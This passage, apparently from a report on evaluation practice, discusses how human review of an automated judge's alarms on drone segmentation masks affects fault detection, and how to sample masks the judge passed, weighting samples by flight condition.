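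How well the monitoring works also depends on the people who review the alarms. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that the share of cases a system passes to people does not show whether the system is acceptable, because the outcome depends on what happens to those cases. Reviewing the 585 alarms at two minutes each would take nearly 20 hours. If tired reviewers dismissed one in ten of the real faults the judge flagged, the judge and reviewers together would catch 81 of the 100 faults instead of 90.

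People should also look at some masks the judge passed, since nothing else will reveal faults it never flags. A small random sample would find these faults slowly, because only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged masks are faulty and a sample of 200 would include at least one only about a fifth of the time. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends having the judge score everything and having people rate more of the cases where its scores predict human ratings poorly. A drone team could check more of the passed masks from fog and low sun than from clear days. It could then estimate the failure rate for all flights by weighting the results by how common each condition is.
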